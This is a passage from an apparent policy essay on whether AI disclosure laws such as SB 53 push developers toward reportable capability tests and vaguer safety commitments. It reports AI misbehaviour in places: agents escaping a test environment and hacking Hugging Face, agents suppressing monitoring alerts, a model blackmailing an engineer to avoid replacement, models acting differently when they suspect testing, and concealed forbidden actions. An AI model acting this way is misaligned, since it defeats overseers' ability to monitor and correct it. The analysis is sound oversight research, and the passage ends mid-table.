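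The mining study is also the most relevant to long-term research, but it doesn't show whether the law affected it. Christensen and colleagues mention that companies might have invested more in safety research after the law, which wouldn't necessarily have slowed production. They had figures for tonnage and working hours, but not for research budgets. Suppose a mine owner paid for more safety checks by cancelling a ten-year project on better ventilation. Citations and injuries would still fall as they did in the study, and any harm from the lost research would come long after the data end in 2013. A shift away from alignment research could go unnoticed for the same reason.

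### What decided whether effort moved

The table sets the three main cases side by side.

| Setting | Reported or rewarded work | Other work | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes (Lu) | Two of five published measures improved | Clinical care hardly changed, but quality of life and administration got worse | No cut in resources found |
| Chicago schools (Jacob) | Mathematics up 0.23 and reading up 0.17 standard deviations | Science up 0.08 and social studies up 0.05 | More students in special education or held back |
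| Mines (Christensen and colleagues) | Fewer serious citations | Fewer minor citations and injuries | Coal output per hour down 7.1% |

The effect of a reporting rule on unreported work seems to have depended mostly on how much that work overlapped with the reported work. The nursing homes are the best evidence for this, because the same rule had different effects within the same homes, depending on how close the unreported care was to the reported care. In mines, the habits that prevent a serious violation probably prevent minor ones too.

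The results also depended on where the extra effort could come from. Mine owners gave up some output to improve safety, and some teachers worked longer hours. A nursing home that can't quickly hire more nurses has to take its nurses' time from other work. Some of these organizations could expand much more easily than others, though none had a strictly fixed budget.

In Chicago, schools' responses depended on how much they stood to gain. Gains in sixth-grade mathematics were 0.16 standard deviations larger at the schools most at risk of probation than among similar students at the safest schools. The at-risk schools also put more students into special education. Strong pressure produced both more learning and more manipulation of the results, and a weaker rule would presumably have produced less of each.

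Good scores also bring a reward only if someone reads them and acts on them. After CMS launched its program, phone calls about nursing homes more than doubled and visits to the nursing home quality section of its website increased tenfold. This shows interest, but researchers still disagree about how much families' choices changed. In the mines, managers may have responded to investors or to seeing their own record in a document they had to sign.

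Finally, narrow preparation raises some scores more easily than others. Chicago's teachers could drill students in arithmetic with fractions, but Jacob suggests reading is harder to break into separate skills. The easier it is to raise a score without improving what it is meant to measure, the less that effort helps the unreported part of the job.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI developers

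AI companies' safety teams share staff and computing power, so one condition for displacement is present. The overlap in the work itself is unknown and probably varies. Testing how often a model lies uses many of the same transcripts and skills as finding out why it lies, so research into why models lie may resemble the unreported clinical care, which held steady. A project on how future models might acquire goals has less in common with this year's tests and is more like the residents' quality of life, which did not improve as a side effect of other work.

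AI companies can probably expand more easily than nursing homes, and they could launch slightly later to allow more testing, much as mine owners accepted lower output to improve safety. In the short run, though, the shortage of experienced researchers makes AI companies more like the nursing homes.

AI disclosure laws give companies weaker incentives than Chicago gave its schools. No disclosure law in the United States or Europe closes a company for a poor score on a virology test, and SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds. Chicago is therefore a poor guide to how much effort companies would shift toward what they report, but companies could respond in similar ways. Schools kept weak students out of the results, and a company that chooses its own tests could leave out the ones on which its model does badly. It could also train the model narrowly for the tests it keeps, much as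 Chicago's teachers could drill arithmetic.

It is mostly unknown whether anyone rewards a company for better results. The laws may still change what AI companies do, even though the companies already published system cards. In the mining study, mine owners' violations had been public for ten years before the law, yet moving them into a document that executives had to sign seems to have changed behavior. If the same happened at AI companies, the effect could be good, as it was in the mines.

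Unlike the three industries, AI companies also have no outsider recording their unreported work. Inspectors counted problems with residents' quality of life, Chicago's students took science tests, and a federal agency recorded minor violations. No agency counts the hours AI companies spend on alignment research, and companies could classify the same project in different ways.

Even with good records, there are too few companies for this kind of study. As an invented example, suppose researchers compared five AI companies that had to report with five that didn't, and the share of safety staff working on alignment normally rose or fell by about 10 percentage points a year at each company. The difference between the two groups would have to reach about 15 points before the usual statistical test could distinguish it from chance. A law could do a lot of damage, or a lot of good, without producing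 a difference that large.

There is also no natural comparison group. CMS began with six states, so researchers could compare them with the others. New York's and Illinois's laws start later than California's, but this doesn't help much because the leading developers already have to comply with California's. Comparing companies just above and just below California's $500 million revenue threshold would be closer to a fair test, but very few companies that train frontier models are near it. To find out whether these laws have displaced research, researchers will have to examine what each company was planning before the laws came in.

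## Why disclosure can also reward vague statements

The argument for legibility bias depends on precise statements helping the companies that make them. Under SB 53, precise statements can also get companies into trouble, because outsiders can check whether they were true. If companies respond by writing more vaguely, the law may reward statements that are safe to make instead of methods that are easy to measure. Numerical capability thresholds could then be at as much of a disadvantage as alignment research.

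### Precise promises and precise results

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework. It also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages that risk, and about whether a large developer is following its framework. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith from this ban. The exemption doesn't cover the duty to follow the framework, so a company that breaks its own framework by honest mistake can still face a penalty. Only the attorney general can sue to collect penalties.

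Suppose one company promises to delay any model that scores above 0.80 on a virology test, and another promises "appropriate measures" if a model shows substantial ability in virology. Each then builds a model that scores 0.83. The first company has to delay the model, break its promise or change its framework. The second can release the model and argue that 0.83 isn't substantial. The second company is no safer than the first, but the attorney general would have a much harder time showing that it had done anything wrong.

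Changing the framework is probably the first company's easiest way out. SB 53 allows this at any time, as long as the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. But lowering a standard in the middle of a launch looks bad, so a cautious lawyer would probably suggest wording the promise loosely from the start. A loose promise also gives employees less to report. SB 53 protects safety staff who tell the attorney general about a violation, but it is hard to tell when a company has violated a promise to do what is appropriate.

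Reporting a past result carries less legal risk than making a promise. If a company says its model scored 0.58 on a test last month, the statement is precise but unlikely to be false, since the company has the records. Saying that an interpretability audit found no sign of hidden goals is riskier, because readers may take it to mean that the model has none. If a hidden goal turned up later, the company would have to argue that its statement had been reasonable, which is harder when experts don't yet trust the method. So fear of liability should mostly discourage companies from committing to numerical thresholds or drawing broad conclusions about a model's goals, while giving them little reason to stop publishing scores.

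### How companies have revised their frameworks

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether frameworks are getting looser. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven companies, recording whether the newer version kept, strengthened, weakened or dropped each commitment, or moved it to another document. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected the commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a given result.

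Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The share stays between 67% and 78% when Zhu leaves out any one company. Companies also added 173 commitments, including 57 in Meta's 2026 revision. If these additions count as changes, the share falls to slightly less than half.

Zhu also checked whether a reader could learn about each change from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. In the other eight pairs, companies clearly identified only 36% of 392 material changes. For another 34%, they mentioned the general type of commitment but not what had happened to it, and they did not mention the remaining 30% at all.

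Companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings clearly, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Their accounts missed 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings altogether, so the gap seems to come mostly from companies describing weakenings more vaguely. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives, since the people who write changelogs may simply be more eager to mention what they have added.

A company can weaken a commitment without making it vaguer. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026, it changed this to at least every twelve months, which is just as precise. It wrote in its changelog that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations", and SB 53 requires a review once a year. This is the clearest case in the study of a company citing regulation as its reason for relaxing a promise.

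The 69 material changes to triggers and thresholds are better evidence of vagueness, because they repeatedly removed numbers. The table gives four examples from Zhu's study.

| Company and date of new version | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress accelerates substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | AI progress accelerates substantially from "historical rates" |
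| Anthropic, February 2026 | Full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of improvements | Risk report every three to six months, with no compute trigger |
| xAI, June 2026 | Model is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK | Criteria, with a margin of security, for judging whether risks are acceptable |
| Naver, July 2026 | Quarterly evaluation, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | Separate criteria for context, use and impact |

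Google DeepMind, which described its revised capability levels as "sharpened", changed its threshold for models that speed up AI research. Under the old wording, if AI progress reached 2.3 times its 2020–2024 rate, the company would have had trouble denying that its model had crossed the threshold. Under the new wording, it could argue about what counts as "substantial" and which years count as "historical". The old wording gave "2x" only as an example, and Zhu's rules treat a change to an example as immaterial if the rule stays the same. But the new wording also drops the fixed years, and it covers only models that have been used to speed up research, not all models that could be.

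The xAI change fits the usual argument least well, because xAI dropped a threshold that was easy to report. The threshold measured honesty, which is a propensity, and xAI had planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks.

### Before and after SB 53 took effect

The share of changes that weakened companies' promises fell from 78% to 72% after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It should have risen if fear of liability had made companies weaken their promises. The share of changes that companies didn't clearly identify rose from 60% to 67%. Both differences are small enough to be chance, even before accounting for the tendency of changes within one revision to resemble each other.

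The two companies with described revisions both before and after that date also moved in opposite directions. At Google DeepMind, the share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them fell from 74% in the September 2025 revision to 38% in the April 2026 revision, while at Anthropic it rose from 82% to 93%. With only three described revisions before the date and five after it, Zhu makes no causal claim.

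The timing of individual changes doesn't show whether SB 53 caused them either. Google DeepMind dropped its "2x" a week before California's governor signed the law, so the law can't have forced the change, although the company could have anticipated it. xAI dropped its honesty threshold six months after the law took effect, but published no explanation.

The coding has weaknesses. Zhu was the only human coder, wrote the rules and had a hypothesis to test. A Claude model helped with the first round, and other Claude runs and models did the reliability checks. The models agreed well with Zhu on whether a change was material and which way it went, but less on whether the company had announced it. On that question, two models that hadn't taken part in the earlier coding scored 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. In the sample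 they coded, they put the share of unclear changes at 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%. The 64% could therefore easily be off by several points, but the general picture is probably right.

These figures also have no baseline. Nobody has counted how often banks or drug companies weaken their voluntary policies, so 75% might be normal for documents that companies write about themselves.

### Anthropic's new scaling policy

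Anthropic made the largest of these revisions in February 2026, when it replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Zhu counts 86 material changes, of which 56 weakened, removed or moved a commitment, four strengthened one and 26 added one.

The most important change was to Anthropic's promise to pause training. Under version 2.2, if a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. Under version 3.0, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it promises to delay its own until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It can end the delay if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. An outsider with access to the company's test results and security records could have checked whether it kept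 the old promise. To show that Anthropic had broken the new one, they would also have to establish how far ahead it was and whether its argument was strong.

Anthropic explained that it wanted commitments it could keep on its own, which would be "difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and it separately set out what it thinks the whole industry should do. This is a serious reason, because no company may be willing to keep a promise to stop while competitors carry on, and publishing such a promise would then mislead people. But critics objected that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and that Anthropic would now judge its own arguments. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had pushed for the change, wanted critics to consider whether it was an improvement instead of assuming that any loosening was bad.

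Liability under SB 53 isn't among these reasons, and the history suggests it wasn't the main cause. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before the governor signed the law. In October 2024, Anthropic had already softened its original promise to pause by giving itself the option of interim safeguards.

Anthropic's explanation was more than 14,000 words, but it left 58 of the 86 changes unclear and didn't mention 27 of them. One of the 27 was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. For most revisions, Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit, but it didn't for this one. SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change, but the company can do that at length without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes also requiring a list of the changes.

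Since December 2025 Anthropic has also had a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose section on updates closely follows the wording of SB 53. A company with two documents could keep its ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and put only what it is sure of in the document it writes for regulators. That would limit the pressure to be vague, because the company could still be precise in the voluntary policy. The company might still be liable for what that policy says, because the ban on misleading statements also applies outside the framework.

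One set of promises became less specific when it moved from the old scaling policy to the compliance framework. The old policy expected security audits to include checks on a sample of controls and periodic tests by renowned outside experts. The framework states that Anthropic regularly tests its controls and has them independently reviewed. Zhu had to use the July 2026 version of the framework because Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier ones from its website. The changelog describes what Anthropic changed in each version, but readers can no longer check those descriptions against the earlier texts.

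### The dispute over an OpenAI release

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on such models to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place.

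OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods (long-range autonomy). It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and had tried to clarify it in the system card released with the model. OpenAI judged from indirect tests and its own experts' opinions that the model lacked this autonomy, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it.

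The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove its claim about autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already outperformed its competitors on long independent tasks. It added that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode didn't think the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and California doesn't appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 since.

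Whoever is right, OpenAI was able to use the ambiguity in its defense. Much of the dispute was about what the framework meant, whereas a clearly worded promise would have limited it to whether the safeguards were in place. The disputed safeguards were meant to prevent misalignment, so vague wording can weaken commitments on alignment as well as on capability thresholds.

The case could also discourage caution. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, OpenAI writes that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "high" threshold but chose to treat it as though it had. If OpenAI had waited for proof, the framework's rules for high-risk models might not have applied, and the Midas Project would have had less to complain about. Another company could conclude that it is safer not to classify a model as "high" until it has to.

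### When published findings become evidence

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing, and that its conduct was a public nuisance. Neither the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) nor the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions a claim under SB 53.

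The suit suggests that vague statements offer only limited protection. According to the Associated Press, Attorney General Rob Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, so general reassurances, like specific thresholds, can create legal risk. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far less than SB 53's maximum, but it also wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. A court could also make the company hand over records, which Stanford law professor Daniel Ho suggests could produce a fuller account of what happened (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

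But the suit also gives companies a reason to keep quiet about alignment problems. Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and OpenAI's research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The complaint's figure of more than 80 losses of control during testing comes from what OpenAI told the state. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. A competitor that hadn't looked for such incidents would have had none to report.

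Saying nothing is also risky, because Bonta accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency too. A company's safest course may be to avoid producing embarrassing findings, which would be worse for safety than finding problems and keeping them secret. This would affect capability tests too, but it seems a bigger danger for research into misbehavior. Customers may like a high score on a hacking test because it shows that a model is powerful, but they have no such reason to like evidence that a model disabled its own monitoring.

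### Other reasons to withhold a finding

SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can therefore tell that something was removed. But if a company's framework never promised an interpretability audit, the company can leave the audit out without redacting anything, so it doesn't have to explain the omission or keep an unredacted version.

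A company may have good reasons to leave an audit out of its disclosures, apart from keeping its methods from competitors. Publishing how an audit detects deception can spoil the audit, because later models may be trained on the description and could learn to avoid whatever the auditors look for. Capability tests have a similar problem, but a company can publish a virology score and keep the questions secret. An audit's result is harder to separate from its method, since "we found nothing" means little to readers who don't know where the auditors looked.

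These reasons would exist without any disclosure law, but they make the law's effects harder to see. When a system card has little about alignment, readers can't tell whether the company did little work, doubts its findings, fears a lawsuit or is protecting a method that works.

### Whether vagueness cancels the bias

A disclosure law might displace safety research that is hard to report, but pressure to be vague could offset some of that effect. A company that promises ten specific tests before every release has to find staff to run them, even if its interpretability team is short of people. If it promises only "appropriate testing", it can run six and leave the interpretability team alone. But a vague promise gives the company no reason to favor research over speed, so it could also use the time saved to launch sooner.

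Vagueness in what companies publish seems more likely to harm both kinds of work. Scores remain safe to report, so companies can keep filling system cards with them, while the thresholds that readers need to interpret those scores become looser. Alignment research gets no more space as a result, because its broad conclusions are among the riskiest things a company can publish and its worst findings can become evidence in court.

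The strength of this pressure will depend on enforcement. Companies were loosening their promises before SB 53, and there is no good evidence that the law has sped this up. If California penalized a company for missing a clear threshold but accepted ambiguity as a defense, other companies would have a strong reason to make vague promises. They would have much less reason to do so if a court interpreted unclear promises against the companies that wrote them.

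## What developers have reported and funded before and since the laws

The last step in the argument is that rewarding reported work draws investment away from everything else. AI companies publish a great deal about their tests, a fair amount about their research, and almost nothing about how they divide money and computing power between the two. SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, less time than many research projects take. The available evidence can therefore rule out some versions of the argument more easily than it can confirm any.

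### Capability thresholds came before the laws

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two years before California's governor signed SB 53. The policy committed the company to testing its models for dangerous abilities and tied its safeguards to what the models could do. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from low to critical on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish frameworks explaining how they would stay below them. When Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks in 2025, 12 companies had published one.

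So the disclosure laws didn't create the preference for capability thresholds. Companies may even have influenced lawmakers to adopt it. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, cite OpenAI's 2023 reply to a request for comment, which suggested that governments focus on developing the "nascent" practice of evaluating risks and capabilities. A year later, when California was considering SB 1047, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the science of evaluation was too new for lawmakers to be very prescriptive. Yew and Judge think evaluations help companies in these debates by steering lawmakers toward voluntary promises about what a company will do if a model reaches some level of ability, and by making the company the technical authority on whether the model has reached that level.

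Yew and Judge don't claim that evaluations are useless. They also make a related charge against alignment techniques, which they think blur who is legally responsible when a model does harm. Lobbying alone therefore doesn't explain why the statutes cover evaluations but not alignment research. Lawmakers may have had no ready-made rule for alignment to copy.

A law can still keep developers using a practice they adopted before it passed. Suppose a company decides in 2028 that its capability tests are no longer informative, because its models recognize them, and wants to move the testers to interpretability. SB 53 would still require the company to describe its thresholds and how it assesses its models against them. The law would then hold back a change the company wanted to make, but comparing 2025 with 2026 would not show that effect.

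The early frameworks also weren't especially good on thresholds and testing. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, the median company scored 17% on risk analysis and evaluation, which covers thresholds, compared with 21% on its plans for treating risks and 20% on governance. If companies had mainly written down whatever was easiest to measure, thresholds should have been the best part of their frameworks. The gaps are small, though, and the criteria come from industries with decades of practice, so that part may just be harder to score well on.

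Another of their results fits the argument better. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks nobody had identified before, and concentrated on familiar categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. A list of known dangers is much easier to report on than an open-ended search. But most of these documents were voluntary, so the gap is evidence of what companies chose to promise without a disclosure law. Stelling and colleagues also warn that a company's documents may not reflect what it does, so the scores are weak evidence of how companies spend their money.

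### Alignment in the system cards

A company could comply with California's law by publishing system cards that contain only capability evaluations. Anthropic and OpenAI report much more than that, and did so before the law took effect.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, included a long alignment assessment with a staged scenario in which the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 added interpretability work. Anthropic's researchers had noticed that the model often suspected it was being tested, so they suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, and in some cases the model then behaved worse. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk that December, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said this work had influenced his thinking. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5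 on 29 September 2025, the day the governor signed SB 53, so the law's duty to publish a transparency report can't have produced the work.

The alignment work continued in 2026. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic audited it with natural language autoencoders, the tool it later used on Mythos 5.1. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the tool helped diagnose unsafe behavior and revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The card for Mythos 5.2 is detailed enough to have a section 6.6.4.10, which covers how well the model can solve problems without writing down its reasoning.

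OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 reported that monitoring of the model's chain of thought flagged about 2.1% of responses as deceptive, compared with 4.8% for the earlier o3. The November 2026 cards for GPT-6.2 cover more kinds of misbehavior. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, they include tests of whether AI agents get around explicit restrictions, mislead users about obstacles, take destructive actions, carry out unauthorized requests from other agents, or break the Model Spec, the company's statement of how its models should behave.

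This is evidence, though not conclusive, against a simple version of the argument, in which companies report only what the law requires and stop writing about alignment. Regulators are an audience for some of this work, because the European Code of Practice covers propensities. Anthropic and OpenAI also had alignment researchers before any of these laws. A company without such a team might well respond to SB 53 by writing only about capability tests.

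The alignment tests in OpenAI's cards are mostly fixed sets of tasks that check for failures the company already knows about, and it tracks the results from one model to the next. OpenAI says it does this because it can't claim progress in alignment without measuring it. This is sensible, but it also means that OpenAI reports alignment much as it reports a virology test, as a number for a particular model. Google DeepMind went further in this direction in 2025 by testing models for stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of their own circumstances). A model would need these abilities to deceive its overseers successfully, so the tests turn part of an alignment question into a capability evaluation.

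In a recent study, OpenAI found that models that often reason about who might be grading them, and how, obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what it had expected. The tests therefore gave the wrong rate of misbehavior, but models that did better on them still tended to do better in real use. A reader of a system card could reasonably trust the ranking of models much more than the percentages.

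If these cards show legibility bias, the bias is only against alignment work that doesn't produce a rate.

### Staff, computing power and published research

The largest recent change in safety staffing that a company has described was the opposite of what the argument predicts. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others. The first group came mainly from the teams that train and run its models. Nothing suggests that Anthropic moved people from alignment research to testing.

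TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* puts the company's staff at around 5,300, so the 100 new people are about 2% of the total. They are probably a much larger share of its technical safety staff, but Anthropic hasn't said how large that staff is or how it will divide the new people among the four areas. The same announcement could describe 90 people going into security and 10 into alignment. Security clearly needed people, since Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

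Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company's shares rose 15.9% that day. Anthropic had been publicly traded for less than two weeks, and many things can move the share price of such a new listing, so the rise is poor evidence that investors like safety work. But they evidently didn't punish Anthropic for spending more on it, even though the announcement included no test score.

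In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei suggests that recruits reward such work. He writes that many chose Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that once a few have, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says he has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, but his claim bears directly on the third link. To be rewarded this way, a practice has to be well known but doesn't have to produce a number, so interpretability research could be rewarded too.

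OpenAI's record is more mixed, and commercial pressure explains much of it. In July 2023 the company promised its new alignment team, Superalignment, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It disbanded the team in May 2024, 16 months before SB 53 became law. When The New Yorker asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, why so many safety researchers had left, he gave a reason unrelated to reporting: his "vibes" didn't fit with much of traditional AI safety (The Decoder, *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*).

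Ten current and former OpenAI employees later described a shift from long-term research to ChatGPT, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that those who didn't work on language models were often refused, or got too little to test their ideas. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this and said that long-term research still received most of the company's computing power and investment.

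Even if the employees are right, this isn't a case of legibility bias. The people who felt neglected included the teams behind OpenAI's image and video generators, whose work has little to do with safety reports. Altman had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2025, after a new Google model beat OpenAI's on independent tests. But someone who looked only at the dates would see long-term research losing resources within weeks of SB 53 taking effect and might wrongly blame the law.

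*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company had paused some training of its most advanced models and introduced monitoring that adds about 20% in computing overhead. This is one of the few public figures for the resources a leading developer devotes to safety. It covers neither capability evaluations nor alignment research, so it can't show how OpenAI divides resources between them. It does show that a company can devote a lot of computing power to safety work that does little for its test results.

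Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing has much better financial data, but no figure for safety. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use, up from $1.20 billion a year earlier. The company treats its computing power as a single shared resource and doesn't disclose how it decides between training, research and serving customers. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he gave no number.

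The fraction spent on safety could also mislead when budgets grow this quickly. Suppose safety research took 10% of the $1.20 billion in 2025 and 5% of the $5.93 billion in 2026. Its share would have halved, but its spending would have more than doubled, from $120 million to about $297 million. The share is relevant to whether safety is falling behind capabilities, but displacement concerns the amount spent.

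Google's spending is no clearer. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts Google DeepMind's explicit spending in 2024 at £1.3 billion, but notes that this excludes most of what the company spends, such as the computing power for its Gemini models. The figure also covers all of DeepMind, not only its safety teams.

Published research is easier to count. On 1 December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 50 posts by its alignment team, 35 by its interpretability team and 39 by its Frontier Red Team, which tests what models can do. Alignment and interpretability together had more than twice as many posts as the Red Team, so Anthropic appears to publish about more than capabilities. But these totals cover each team's whole history, so they don't show whether the balance changed after SB 53. A short update also counts the same as a major paper, and the interpretability team publishes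 much of its work on a separate website.

The survey's 2025 list for Google DeepMind is also varied. Its 14 outputs include the tests of stealth and papers on interpretability, on monitoring a model's chain of thought, and on training methods meant to make models less likely to flatter users or pursue unwanted long-term plans. A list like this is a useful baseline for a later comparison if the same people compile the later list by the same rules.

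Staff numbers, the most natural measure of displacement, are becoming less useful because AI does more of the work. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode has criticized Anthropic for having Claude lead 26% of its AI development tasks. If AI agents also do a growing share of safety research, a company could double its alignment work without hiring anyone, or cut that work without losing staff by giving the agents' computing power to another project. The computing power used for safety research would be a better measure, but companies don't publish it.

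### Anthropic's change of interpretability priorities

The clearest change in a team's research since SB 53 took effect is at Anthropic, and it at first looks like legibility bias. For years, the company's interpretability team mainly tried to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into interpretable parts and working out how those parts produce a model's behavior. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had moved toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned behavior that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning, and on finding the causes of unwanted behavior. It also continues some basic research into how models reason and generalize.

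The old program was very hard to report. A partial map of a network's components doesn't support a short statement about whether a new model is safe, and the full map might have taken many years. The new work can produce findings about particular models in time for a system card. This is roughly the change someone would have expected in 2025 if they thought disclosure laws would push interpretability researchers toward quick results.

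Lindsey gives other reasons. One is that the old goal proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have begun to work well enough for Anthropic to use in its monitoring. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. Another is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If what a model writes reveals less about its reasoning, people have more need to examine its internal activity.

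Lindsey also mentions actual misbehavior, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. He says these incidents created a need for investigations into their causes and for "legible public communication" about them. This is the closest he comes to citing disclosure as a motive, but people would presumably have demanded an explanation even if no statute required one. SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents may add to the pressure, because finding out why a model attacked a real system will often require knowing what was going on inside it.

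Public communication therefore seems to have helped interpretability as a field, contrary to the usual argument that it would lose out. Within the field, it may have helped short projects at the expense of long ones. The case is more like a company replacing a ten-year study with several one-year studies on related questions than a simple shift from research to testing, because Anthropic didn't move these researchers into capability evaluation.

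Google DeepMind's team made a similar change earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that over the past year they had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to what they call pragmatic interpretability, in which they try to solve safety problems directly and check their progress against experimental results. Most of that year came before the governor signed SB 53, and all of it before the law took effect. That two leading teams made the same change a year apart suggests a common cause in the research itself.

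Disappointment with the old methods was justified. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a 2023 breakthrough in which researchers found combinations of artificial neurons that seemed to stand for particular concepts. By 2024 and 2025, the results were much less clear. Teams that mapped the same model produced different maps, and a combination that supposedly meant "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no obvious connection. For practical purposes such as lie detection, the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods. Google DeepMind's researchers published their own negative results in 2025 and gave the approach lower priority.

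One of the newer tools is the natural language autoencoder. To build one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model they want to study. They train one copy to describe a set of internal numbers in words, and the other to reconstruct the numbers from the description. A description that leaves out too much makes the reconstruction worse, so training pushes the first copy toward informative descriptions. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, which is one reason the researchers check them by other methods. AI agents investigating a model with a planted flaw did better with the tool than without it.

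So technical progress explains the timing at least as well as disclosure does. The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because researchers have their own reasons to like measurable results. The same 2025 survey describes pragmatic interpretability as a way to have an "immediate, measurable impact" on safety problems.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* describes an approach that relies on lightweight tools and stand-in tasks that quickly show whether an idea works. Without such checks, a team may spend five years on a theory before finding that it was wrong. The features that make research easy to report can also make it easier to correct, so a researcher who prefers them isn't necessarily responding to a regulator.

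### Rival explanations

At least four other explanations could account for changes that look like legibility bias. The table lists the predictions of each, alongside those of the disclosure argument.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the record shows |
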